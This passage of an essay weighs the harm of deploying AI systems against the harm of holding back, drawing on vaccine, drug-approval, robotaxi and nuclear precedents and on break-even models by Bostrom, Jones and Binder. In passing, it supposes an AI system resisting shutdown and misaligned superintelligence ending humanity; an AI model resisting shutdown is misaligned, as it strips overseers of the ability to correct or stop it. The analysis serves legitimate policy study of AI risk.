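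It is much harder to estimate how many children died because of the withdrawal. Replacement vaccines arrived in 2006 and 2008, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, and about four million children died of rotavirus in the seven years before the first of them. RotaShield would have saved only a fraction of those children. If it had reached a tenth of the children at risk and halved their chance of dying, it would have prevented 30,000 deaths a year, or 210,000 in total. Both assumptions are guesses, because poor countries might have been slow to buy the vaccine and it might have worked less well there. The delay also had a benefit, because the manufacturers of the replacement vaccines had to run much larger trials to rule out a similar danger, which gave parents better-tested products.

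### Drug approval

A regulator of medicines can make two mistakes. It can approve a drug that doesn't work, or reject one that does. Trials in the United States usually limit the chance of approving a useless drug to 2.5%, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which limit would minimise the total expected harm to patients instead. Put simply, they minimised

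expected harm = P(useless) × α × harm of approving it + P(works) × β × harm of rejecting it + harm during the trial

where α is the chance that a useless drug passes the trial and β is the chance that a working drug fails it. In a trial of fixed size, a stricter test lowers α and raises β. A larger trial can lower both, but it also gives more patients an ineffective treatment, since half of the participants receive a placebo or the existing therapy. The harm of a wrong decision grows with the number of people who have the disease, so a drug for 100,000 patients deserves a larger trial than a drug for 10,000.

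The harm of rejecting a working drug comes from data on how much death and disability each disease causes in the United States. The harm of approving a useless one comes from its side effects, which the model assumes to exist as a worst case. A 2015 working paper by Montazerhodjat and Lo has these results among its 25 diseases:

| Disease | Best limit on approving a useless drug | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|
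| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% | 2.5% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% | 2.5% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% | 2.5% |

For pancreatic cancer, 279 of every 1,000 useless drugs tested would pass, compared with 25 under the usual rule. Only about 1% of patients with the most advanced stage survive for five years, so missing a drug that works harms them far more than trying one that fails. Prostate cancer is less deadly, and the usual limit for it is about twice as lax as it should be. Isakov and colleagues later put the share of useless drugs that would pass at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, so the contrast remained after the revision.

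These results quantify Fischhoff's point about alternatives, since the same allowed chance of a mistake is too cautious for one disease and too reckless for another. Montazerhodjat and Lo also observe that the usual limits on that chance came from manufacturing, and rejecting a good product does much less harm than withholding a cure.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the contrast. They depend on how likely a drug is to work before anyone tests it and on how one weighs side effects against an untreated disease. Dying patients weigh those harms differently from a company that fears lawsuits. The calculation also assumes a fixed supply of drugs. If more than a quarter of useless drugs could pass, companies would have a reason to submit more of them, and doctors would have less reason to believe that an approved drug works.

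### Automated cars

About 35,200 people died on American roads in 2015. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a report from the policy research institute RAND, compares releasing automated cars to the public once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The researchers modeled 500 scenarios, which differed in, for example, how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve. Releasing the cars early could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*.

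The first cars would save very few of those lives. If automated cars drove a tenth of all miles and were 10% safer, they would prevent about 350 of the 35,200 deaths (10% of 10%). The large totals depend on wide adoption and on improvement after release, so they would be smaller if early release provoked a backlash that slowed both. Waiting looks worse if the cars need experience on public roads to become safer, and better if developers can learn as much from simulations and supervised driving.

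Real crash data can now be compared with this forecast, mostly from Waymo, the largest American operator of robotaxis. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, published an independent study, *Rise of the machines*. Companies must report even trivial contact, while human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers read each crash report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, according to Carrier Management (2026), or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years. Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers more miles and more serious crashes.

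| | IIHS | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021–2024 | To June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Fewer police-reportable crashes | 68% | – |
| Fewer crashes with injuries | 81% | 82% |
| Fewer crashes with serious injury or death | – | 95% |

The two sources agree closely on injuries, which makes it unlikely that Waymo's favorable result comes only from bias in its own analysis, but both have gaps. During the IIHS study, the driverless cars did not use freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and they often drove empty, so fewer people were on board to be hurt (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The advantage also varied by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports it as 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and reports that in Austin the cars crashed slightly more often than people did, though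 the sample was small. Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and also excludes freeways from it.

RAND's forecast was about deaths, and there is not yet enough data to tell whether it was right. Roughly one person dies on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have covered. Even zero deaths over that distance would be weak evidence of a large improvement.

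Waymo's cars have 81% or 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which is better than the 75% that the more cautious policy would have required. The data therefore show that keeping cars this safe off the road would have led to deaths, or at least injuries. It is still unknown whether it would have been wise to release cars that were barely better than human drivers, as Kalra and Groves recommended, because Waymo did not do that.

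### Limits set against an alternative

In the cases so far, researchers weighed the harm of going ahead against the harm of holding back, either afterwards or as outsiders. On at least two occasions, the people responsible for a dangerous technology reportedly made this comparison themselves when they set a limit.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals for power plants in 1986. Koessler and colleagues cite a preliminary version from 1983 as an example of consulting the public about a threshold. Under one of the goals, the risk to society from nuclear plants should be comparable to or lower than the risk from generating electricity with "viable competing technologies", which in practice meant mainly coal. The same goal says nuclear power should not add significantly to other risks to society.

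The Commission used background risks to put numbers on its goals. For an average person living near a plant, the chance of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the chance of dying in all other accidents. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the limit came to 5 in 10 million a year. A similar 0.1% limit covers deaths from cancer.

Judging by the German estimates, coal is a lenient standard. A regulator who required only that reactors be no more dangerous than coal could have accepted hundreds of deaths a year from nuclear power. The Commission prevented this by requiring a plant to satisfy both conditions, so the risks of competing technologies could lower the acceptable risk from a reactor but never raise it. An AI regulator could adopt the same rule for the alternatives to deployment. Someone who thinks the harm of inaction should sometimes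 justify a higher risk would object that this rule repeats Germany's mistake.

The other case involves a risk of human extinction. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to set off nuclear fusion in the nitrogen of the air and burn up the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who led much of the early American bomb research, had to consider whether to continue. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him for a 1959 magazine article and wrote that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. By her account, the calculated risk was slightly lower, so the project went ahead. Stopping might have let Nazi Germany build the bomb first, but Compton told her that even slavery under the Nazis would be better than ending humanity.

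Probably no one used this number at the time. Buck published it 17 years after the event. Hans Bethe, who had checked Teller's idea in 1942, later insisted that ignition had never been a matter of probability because it was impossible. Teller and two colleagues completed a technical report on the question in 1946, which contains no such probability. They compared the energy that fusion in the air would release with the energy that would escape as radiation, and found that the losses were always greater. Compton may have thought of the three-in-a-million figure later, or Buck may have misunderstood a safety margin.

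Compton reportedly set a limit of three in a million on the chance that the bomb would kill everyone. Taken at face value, this was strict. With about 2.3 billion people alive, it amounted to 6,900 expected deaths, in a war that killed tens of millions. Someone who cared only about the number of deaths, and who believed that the bomb would prevent a Nazi victory, would have accepted a much higher risk. The reported limit suggests that Compton thought extinction far worse than the deaths it would involve. The case also shows that the threat used to justify a risk can disappear before the risk is taken. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested the first bomb in July.

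### How far the comparison with AI holds

The same method applies to AI. An estimate of the harm of holding back needs a realistic account of what people would do instead, and it can differ greatly between populations, as it did for RotaShield. The cases also give fair reason to suspect that regulators neglect this harm, because deaths from coal smoke or cold homes attract less attention than a reactor accident.

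These cases are weaker evidence that caution is usually a mistake. Economists write about the German phase-out because it looks like an expensive error, and a list of such errors leaves out the occasions when holding back was right. In the early 1960s the FDA kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market while it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that harmful drugs have reached patients in the United States and Europe even under the current limits.

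The numbers apply only to uses of AI that can fail in small and frequent ways, such as driving or medical diagnosis. A useless cancer drug harms only the patients who take it, and there are enough drugs and car crashes for analysts to estimate rates of harm. For a catastrophe that has never happened, a clean record is weak evidence of safety. To show with 95% confidence that a launch has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a regulator would need about 3,000 comparable launches without one, but each new AI system differs from those before it.

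People could also correct their mistakes in these cases. About a million American children received RotaShield before the CDC intervened. At one or two obstructions per 10,000 children, that means 100 to 200 were injured. Fifteen reports were enough to start the investigation that ended the harm. Nobody could correct a mistake that caused human extinction, and an AI system that resisted being shut down might make even a smaller disaster hard to stop.

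Correction can be difficult even when the danger is small and visible. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the recall had worked. According to The Machine Record, most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the new software was on all its cars. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so the company and the regulator had a second chance to fix the fault before a child was hurt.

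## The break-even risk in a single yes-or-no choice

In the simplest case, a developer must decide today whether to launch an AI system, and if the developer declines, nobody will ever launch it. Real decisions are seldom this stark, because people can usually wait. But this case shows how much the tolerable risk depends on the size of the hoped-for gain, and the best-known argument for accepting a very high risk starts from it.

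### The formula

Let a catastrophe be worth 0 and the status quo 1. A successful launch is worth 1 + g, where g is the gain from success compared with everything a catastrophe would destroy. Let d be the deployment risk and p the probability that a catastrophe happens anyway if nobody launches the system. Assume that a successful launch removes this second danger completely. The expected values are then:

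- launch now: (1 − d) × (1 + g)
- never launch: 1 − p

The break-even risk is the deployment risk at which the two options come out equally good:

break-even risk = 1 − (1 − p) / (1 + g)

If success removes the existing risk but brings no other benefit, g is 0 and the break-even risk equals p. A developer could then accept a 2% chance of catastrophe from deploying the system to remove a 2% chance of catastrophe without it. If g is 0.01 instead, the break-even risk rises to about 3%. If there is no risk of catastrophe without the system, but success is worth 35 times the status quo, the break-even risk is 97%.

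| Catastrophe risk if nobody launches (p) | Gain from success (g) | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 2% |
| 2% | 0.01 | 3.0% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 33.3% |
| 2% | 0.5 | 34.7% |
| 0 | 34 | 97.1% |
| 2% | 34 | 97.2% |

When p and the gain are both small, the break-even risk is roughly their sum, so a gain worth 1% of everything at stake raises it about as much as a 1% chance of catastrophe without deployment. When the gain is large, p hardly matters. Anyone who defends a deployment risk of 50% or 90% is therefore relying on the size of the gain, even if they talk mostly about wars and pandemics.

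The formula needs adjusting if a successful launch would remove only part of the danger. If it removed half of a 2% risk and brought no other gain, the break-even risk would be about 1%. The gain can also be negative, for instance if a system works as its owners intend but lets them dominate everyone else. With p at 2% and g at −0.05, the break-even risk is negative, so no deployment risk is low enough to justify launching.

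It is hard to say what g should be, because it is a ratio of two differences in value. A g of 34 means that the gain from today's world to success is 34 times the gain from extinction to today's world. People who estimate g usually measure value in years of life or in consumption.

### Forty years of life against 1,400

Bostrom counts the years that people now alive can expect to live. He puts the average at 40 without superintelligence, which is roughly life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age of the world's population (a little over 30). With superintelligence, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. If the risk stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by the yearly risk, which in this case is about 1,400 years.

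If a failed launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − d) × 1,400 is more than 40, so d must be below 97%. This is the g = 34 case in the table above. If a successful launch added only 20 years to life expectancy, raising it from 40 to 60, the limit would be 33%.

His general condition also allows for the quality of life:

d < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If life after the launch is twice as good as now, the limit rises from 97.1% to 98.6% in the first case and from 33% to 67% in the second, so quality matters much more when the gain in years is small.

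Wars and pandemics affect this condition by raising m₀. If they add a 0.1% yearly chance that everyone dies, and superintelligence would remove that risk, m₀ rises from 2.5% to 2.6% and the limit rises from 97.1% to about 97.3%. Nearly all of Bostrom's result comes from ageing and disease.

He offers the calculation to correct writers who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. He thinks a better comparison is a heart patient considering bypass surgery. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it works, it brings many more years in better health. The analogy correctly implies that staying as we are is not safe for any individual.

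The comparison with a patient, however, makes a desperate gamble look more natural than it is, because most people alive are not in the patient's position. A patient with six months to live who could gain 17.5 years and a healthy 33-year-old who could gain 1,400 years both stand to gain 35 times the life they have left. Under the formula, both should accept an operation that kills 19 patients in 20. Some people with six months left might agree to it, but very few healthy people would.

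Their refusal isn't necessarily a mistake, because the 1,000th year of life may be worth less to someone than the next one. Bostrom observes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. In his later models, he allows for this declining value with a mild curve from health economics. Applied directly to the two life expectancies, the curve makes 35 times as many years worth about 14 times as much, which lowers the break-even risk only to 93%. The effect is much larger for someone who thinks no life, however long, could be worth more than twice the 40 years they already expect. Their break-even risk can never exceed 50%.

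Discounting matters more than the mild curve. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before, the distant centuries count for almost nothing. The 40 years shrink to the equivalent of 18, the 1,400 shrink to 33, and the break-even risk falls to 44%. Bostrom's tables are consistent with this. At a 3% discount rate, with no prospect of making the system safer by waiting, the best choice is to launch if the risk of extinction is 20% and never to launch if it is 50%.

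Replying to a reader, Bostrom wrote that it would be highly misleading to call the 97% risk acceptable. Under the model's assumptions, launching raises life expectancy up to that level of risk, but the model omits much that matters, including how the benefits are spread across people. The distinction is fair, but readers of his paper can easily miss it. In the abstract, he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition without qualification, and he restricts the analysis to existing people a sentence later.

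### Consumption and survival in Jones's model

Jones (2023) asks the same question about income, comparing faster growth in consumption with the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (final version in *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024). He starts with how much Americans already pay to avoid death. The values that economists put on a life imply that a year of life in the United States is worth around $250,000. The average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

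In the first version of the model, society chooses how long to run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Running it for one more year is worthwhile as long as

yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

where the value of a year of life is in years of consumption. At today's value of six, the highest tolerable risk is 10% / 6, or about 1.7% a year. Jones tries risks of 1% and 2%, which he admits are made up. At 2%, society should shut the AI down immediately. At 1% it should run the AI, and stop once people have become rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption.

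How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. The AI should then run for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much as today, at a total extinction risk of one in three. If γ is 2, welfare has a ceiling, and every doubling of consumption closes half the remaining distance to it. The AI should then run for only four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

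The second version is closer to a yes-or-no choice. Society either adopts the AI and accepts a one-time risk that everyone dies, or goes without it and keeps growing at the usual 2%. The table gives the highest tolerable risk of extinction.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

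The most surprising result is in the middle column, where even unlimited wealth does not justify a 10% chance of extinction once γ is 2 or more. If being dead is worth 0 and life at today's average American consumption is worth 6, then for γ = 2 no amount of consumption can raise that value above 7. Infinite consumption therefore raises the value of life by one sixth, and the break-even formula gives a risk of 1 − 6/7, or 14%. But people would also get richer without AI. At Jones's growth and discount rates, ordinary growth would deliver half of that benefit, which lowers the break-even risk to 7%.

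Longer life has no such ceiling in the model. Jones writes that lower mortality is "in the same units" as existential risk, since both are chances of dying. He supposes that AI halves yearly mortality from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. People in the model discount the future by a further 1% a year, so the combined rate at which future years lose value falls from 2% to 1.5%. This alone gives a break-even risk of 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%, and higher consumption adds a few percentage points.

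Jones and Bostrom work in different traditions but therefore agree on what mainly determines the break-even risk. A developer who expects AI mainly to make people richer can justify an extinction risk of a few percent at most, unless γ is close to 1. Jones finds the results for γ this low unappealing, since at 1 or below, any risk short of certain death would be worth taking for infinite consumption. To justify a risk of 25% or more, a developer has to expect AI to help people live much longer.

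Poorer people should accept more risk than richer ones, because extra consumption is worth more to them. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average should tolerate a risk of up to 4% a year for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should tolerate only 0.8%. Even if everyone agreed about the danger, a single threshold for the whole world would be too strict for poorer people and too lax for richer ones, who include most of the people who run AI companies.

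In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) considers paying to reduce the risk rather than accepting it. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per capita. If the risk is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if people place no value on future generations.

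The yes-or-no framing is limited because it leaves out ways to reduce the risk. Launching at a 5% risk may be better than not launching and still be a poor choice, if people could have reduced the risk to 2% through sacrifices they would gladly have made.

### Whether future people count

Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view in the 2026 paper, so the only loss he counts from a failed launch is the remaining years of eight billion people's lives. On the impersonal view, the loss also includes the lives of everyone who would have been born later.

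Bostrom's earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), is the standard case for putting a lower risk of extinction ahead of speed. Bostrom argued that advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy people across the reachable universe, so every year of delay loses a great deal of value. He concluded that utilitarians should maximise the probability that humanity gets there at all, rather than hurry. Suppose the good future would last a billion years, with every year equally valuable. A one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it, so the cut would be worth a delay of ten million years.

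The two views differ most clearly when the choice is between launching now and launching a perfectly safe system in a hundred years. Nearly everyone alive today will be dead by then, so on the person-affecting view waiting a century is about as bad as never launching, and the break-even risk stays near 97%. On the impersonal view, the lost century hardly matters, and the break-even risk is the chance that humanity dies out during the wait from something the system would have prevented. If the system would halve the background hazard, that chance is about 0.4% on the estimates of the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2% on those of the tournament's experts, and a little under 4% on Ord's broader measure of existential catastrophe. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for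 humanity, and that selfish actors should accept more.

The impersonal view favours caution here because a later launch is possible. If the alternative is never launching, it can justify enormous risks. A species that faces a constant yearly risk of extinction has an expected survival time, in years, of one divided by that risk. A system that permanently halved the risk would therefore double humanity's expected future, and the break-even risk would be 50%, by the same arithmetic that Bostrom applies to a person's life. If people could settle other star systems only with superintelligence, success might be worth millions of times the status quo, and the break-even risk would be close to 100%.

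Jones finds the same reversal when he gives more weight to the future. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, and γ is 3, a lower discount rate reduces the tolerable risk from 2.6% to 0.9%, and the tolerable risk approaches zero as the discount rate does. If AI also halves mortality, the lower discount rate raises the tolerable risk from 27% to 91%. The second result assumes that people who forgo AI never find another way to halve mortality, even over thousands of years. It also assumes a constant birth rate, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, Jones finds that doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

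Both views have consequences that most people reject. A reader of Bostrom's paper objected that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. A defender can answer that earlier generations had no credible route to immortality, so by the paper's reasoning they should not have gambled. But if people in 1900 had been offered a gamble with a 5% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 95% chance of extinction, by the same reasoning they should have taken it, and the loss of everyone born since would have counted for nothing.

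The impersonal view may err in the opposite direction. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that a prominent argument from the value of the far future goes too far because it implies that the present generation should make extreme sacrifices to reduce existential risk. They conclude that democratic governments cannot use the argument to guide policy, and they think governments don't need it because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Their objection is about spending, but it applies equally to delaying AI. On the impersonal view, a government should let a billion people die of curable diseases if that lowers the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point, and few voters would accept this.

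### What existing people care about

Critics of Bostrom's paper often accept that only existing people count but deny that these people care only about their own years of life. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. The mathematician Olle Häggström similarly complains in *Full speed ahead!* that the calculation leaves out his concern for future generations.

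Bostrom replies that concern for children and concern for parents should roughly cancel out. Parents and grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of the young, who have time to wait, but younger people also love parents who are close to death and would gain from an early launch. This is reasonable for relatives who are already alive, but it does not account for grandchildren who have yet to be born.

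He has no comparable reply on humanity's survival. He agrees that people have such preferences and says they belong in an analysis of existential risk, which he has put off and may never write. How much they matter can be worked out with a small change to the formula. Suppose a person values the survival of humanity s times as much as their own remaining life, and loses both in a catastrophe. The status quo is then worth 1 + s and success 1 + g + s, so with p = 0

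break-even risk = 1 − (1 + s) / (1 + g + s)

| Value of humanity's survival, in multiples of one's own remaining life | Launch raises life expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years | From 40 to 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 33% |
| 1 | 94% | 20% |
| 10 | 76% | 4.3% |
| 100 | 25% | 0.5% |

A mild attachment to humanity barely changes the 97% break-even risk if one expects lives of 1,400 years and values every year equally. Critics are therefore mistaken to think that any concern for the future refutes that figure. But the same attachment changes the break-even risk a great deal when the expected gain is modest.

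Readers disagreed about how strongly people are attached to humanity's survival. One argued that the attachment must be weak, because people are having fewer children and keep burning cheap fossil fuels, and cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked plainly did not find extinction uniquely bad. Another answered that governments plan for nuclear waste over hundreds of years, and that any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until death. The infertility example is the better test, because nobody's own survival is at stake, and most people would probably agree with the politician. It shows that people care about humanity's survival, but not whether they would give up one year of their own lives for it or all their remaining years.

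Häggström doubts that people would accept the gamble on any terms. He expects that the average person would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, and would think it crazy to ask. He considers it paternalistic to reply that people are confused about what is good for them and would choose differently on reflection, and he thinks this reply is especially hard to defend when the benefit comes with a 95% chance that everyone dies. He also criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent, which is a separate question from what the break-even risk is.

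Bostrom's general defence is that he was examining one ethical view at a time. He thinks the person-affecting view deserves some seats in a "moral parliament", in which a person who is unsure about ethics gives each theory a say according to how plausible it is, but he does not argue that the view is correct. He adds that governments come closer to benefiting their present citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. That is a good reason to do the calculation. Kulveit nevertheless expects people to quote the surgery analogy as if the paper had shown that faster development is desirable, and Bostrom concedes that this is plausible. Häggström objects that Bostrom himself could use the restriction to existing people to disown what Häggström regards as reckless policy recommendations.

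Another reader used a footnote in the paper to make the 97% look worse. According to the footnote, the risk can be treated as the expected fraction of people who die. A 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the other 3% lives of 1,400 years, since both raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Almost everyone would find the plan monstrous, yet anyone who cares at all about the future should prefer it to a 97% chance of extinction, because 240 million survivors could rebuild.

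Bostrom answered that there may be reasons to treat killing people at random differently from allowing technology to progress, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when the chances were equal. Both points are sound, but they concern rights and fairness, which life expectancy does not measure. His reply therefore supports the reader's view that an increase in life expectancy cannot by itself justify a launch.

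### How much longer people would live

Several readers called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate a point. He noted that his fuller models, which include discounting and the declining value of extra years, do not always favour an immediate launch even if people could live for a billion years. That is a good defence against the charge that he chose the number to get his result, but it does not show that superintelligence would end ageing, which the whole calculation assumes. The paper's main conclusion is that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. This is described as "clear" in one online copy and "plausible" in the other, and "plausible" fits the evidence better.

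An average also doesn't show who gets the extra years. One reader asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires lived to 1,400. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and the break-even risk would be about 1 in 80,000. The break-even risk would be 25% if one person in a hundred received the treatment, and 77% if one in ten did. The paper sets aside such questions of distribution. The billionaire case is extreme because expensive treatments often become cheap, but people who die before the price falls gain nothing.

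Other readers objected that superintelligence may not be the only way to live much longer. Medicine might slow ageing without it, and some people hope to have their bodies frozen until doctors can revive them. Either would give people more than 40 more years of life without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that such progress would favour a slower pace, but he regards progress in longevity medicine as slow so far and the social obstacles to freezing as formidable. He adds that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could ruin these hopes in the meantime. The chance of a much longer life without superintelligence would have to be quite high to lower the break-even risk much. If people now alive had a 10% chance of reaching 1,400 years this way, the break-even risk would still be 87%. A 50% chance would lower it to 49%.

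The assumption that a failed launch is worth exactly zero is just as open to dispute. One reader feared that a few powerful people would use obedient AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. If such an outcome were as bad as success is good, the break-even risk for g = 34 would fall from 97% to 49%. Bostrom mentions that zero could also be too low, since misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. In that case, people could tolerate a higher probability of misalignment than the zero assumption implies. Nobody has good evidence about which of these outcomes is more likely, so zero is only a convenient midpoint.

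### From 97% to below 1%

The table below starts from Bostrom's basic result, and each later row changes one more assumption. The ten extra years in the third row come from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which expects American life expectancy by 2100 to be ten years higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. This overstates the gain for people now alive, many of whom will be dead by then.

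| Assumption | Break-even risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| A launch raises life expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years | 97% |
| People discount future years by 3% a year | 44% |
| A launch adds 10 years of life instead of 1,360 | 9% |
| People value humanity's survival at ten times their own remaining life | 0.9% |
| A launch also removes a 2% risk of extinction from other causes | 2.9% |

The size of each step depends on the order of the changes, but the final threshold does not. None of the changes concerns how dangerous the AI system is. Two people could agree on every fact about its safety and still set thresholds a hundred times apart, because one expects medicine to abolish ageing and the other expects only slow improvement, or because one minds the end of humanity much more than the other.

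The last row includes the risk of inaction again. Removing a 2% danger of extinction triples the break-even risk in that row, but would have raised it by less than a tenth of a percentage point in the top row. The danger that humanity dies out without AI therefore matters much more to people who expect modest gains from AI than to those who expect the largest.

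## How waiting for safer systems changes the threshold

A developer who declines to launch an AI system today can usually launch it later, after more work on its safety. This option makes the break-even risk much lower than the 97% that Bostrom calculated for a choice between now and never, because launching now may be better than never launching but worse than launching in five years.

If safety work succeeds, each year of delay lowers the transition risk, which is the one-off danger of the launch itself. But each year also adds state risk, which builds up for as long as people remain in a vulnerable situation, such as living with nuclear weapons and without whatever protection a superintelligent system might offer.

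### When another year stops being worth it

Binder's 2021 model turns this exchange into a rule. It assumes that a successful launch removes the background hazard for good and that a failed one ends humanity's prospects. Humanity comes through only if it survives until the launch and the launch then succeeds. Let δ be the background hazard of extinction per year and d the deployment risk, so the chance of a successful launch is 1 − d. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

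yearly gain in the chance of success / chance of success > δ

and the best time to launch is when the two sides are equal. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of success today and would have an 82% chance next year. That is a proportional gain of 2.5%, so the developer should wait unless humanity has more than a 2.5% chance of dying out from other causes during the year.

To get a threshold from this rule, suppose that safety work lowers the deployment risk at a steady proportional rate λ. The chance of success then rises by λd a year, and the two sides are equal when λd / (1 − d) = δ. Solving for d gives

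break-even risk = δ / (δ + λ)

If λ is 10% a year, the break-even risk is about 1% when the background hazard is 0.1% a year and about 9% when it is 1% a year. The system's present risk, d, affects only how long the developer has to wait for the risk to fall to the break-even level, not the level itself. The wait is ln(d / break-even risk) / λ years. If d is 20%, that is 30 years with the lower hazard and 8 years with the higher one.

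If safety work achieves nothing, λ is 0 and the break-even risk is 100%, because a constant hazard would eventually kill everyone and any chance of escaping it is better than none.

The model assumes that success removes the whole hazard, which favors deployment. If success removed only half, and the aim were to give humanity the longest expected future, the break-even risk would also halve, from 1% to 0.5%. It would be 0.2% if success removed half of a hazard of 0.04% a year, the rate implied by expert forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

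Binder adds that a government or company concerned with its own survival faces a higher hazard than humanity does, since many wars would destroy a state without destroying the species. It should therefore accept a higher deployment risk. Publishing a safety technique could then increase the danger if it lowered the risk enough for a selfish actor to launch, but not enough for humanity to want a launch. However, the selfish actor would have launched anyway once ordinary progress had lowered the risk to its threshold, so publishing the technique does harm only if someone more cautious would otherwise have launched first.

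### The same rule for people now alive

On the person-affecting view, the hazard that matters is each person's own chance of dying. Bostrom puts it at 1/40 a year before a successful launch (m₀) and 1/1,400 afterwards (m₁). A short delay changes life expectancy in three ways. People live through the delay itself, which is a small gain. Some of them die during it, at the rate m₀, and each loses the (1 − d)/m₁ years they could have expected from the launch. The survivors face a safer launch, which is worth λd/m₁ years for each year of delay. The gains equal the loss when

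1 + λd/m₁ = m₀(1 − d)/m₁

which rearranges to

break-even risk = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ)

The threshold is about 19% if λ, the rate at which waiting reduces the risk, is 10% a year, and 97% if λ is 0. Choosing between deploying now and never deploying is therefore the special case in which waiting does not make the system safer.

| Hazard that launching would remove | Per year | Break-even risk of extinction | Wait from a starting risk of 20% |
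|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from other causes | 0.1% | 1.0% | 30 years |
| Extinction from other causes | 1% | 9.1% | 8 years |
| Nearly all deaths of people now alive | 2.5% | 19.4% | 3.5 months |

Bostrom's appendix contains the same formula but gives a wait of 8 months in the last case. This is because he uses "10% a year" to mean that the risk is exactly 10% lower after twelve months, a continuous rate of 10.5%. His break-even risk is then 18.6%, slightly further from the starting risk of 20%.

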